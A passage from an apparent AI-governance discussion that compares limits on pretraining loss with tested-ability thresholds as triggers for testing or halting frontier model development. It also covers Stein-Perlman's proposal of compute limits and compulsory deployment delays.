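| Pretraining loss | Companies build dangerous models without reaching the limit | Companies hold back models that would have been safe |
| Tested abilities with a margin | A test finds the danger after the company has trained the model, and perhaps used it | Companies introduce protections earlier than necessary |

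The failure in the first row is harder to notice, because a company can comply fully with a limit on loss while reinforcement learning makes its models dangerous. With ability tests, the next round should reveal the mistake, if it covers the right ability and the model performs as well as it can. But a limit on loss can also hold back models with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which no list of ability thresholds can do.

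Companies could use forecast loss to decide when to test a model. For example, they could agree to run extra tests on any planned model with a forecast loss below 0.70, both during training and before employees use it. An error in the forecast would then make the tests slightly early or late, but would not by itself determine whether the model was judged safe. Companies would still need separate tests after major advances in reinforcement learning, because the forecast would not account for those advances.

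Choosing the level at which to require tests or stop development would still take judgement. Relief agencies can act when the forecast probability of flooding reaches a chosen level because past forecasts show how reliable such forecasts are. There is no comparable record for forecasts of dangerous AI abilities. A company that fears a late warning more than an unnecessary delay should set its limits earlier than its best forecast suggests.

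Other proposals depend less on predicting abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred limits on compute, followed by compulsory delays before deployment. Better methods can still get more out of the same amount of compute, although Stein-Perlman wants the limits to restrain AI research as well as training runs. A delay lets people examine a finished model without having predicted its abilities, but it doesn't protect them from what the model does inside the company in the meantime.
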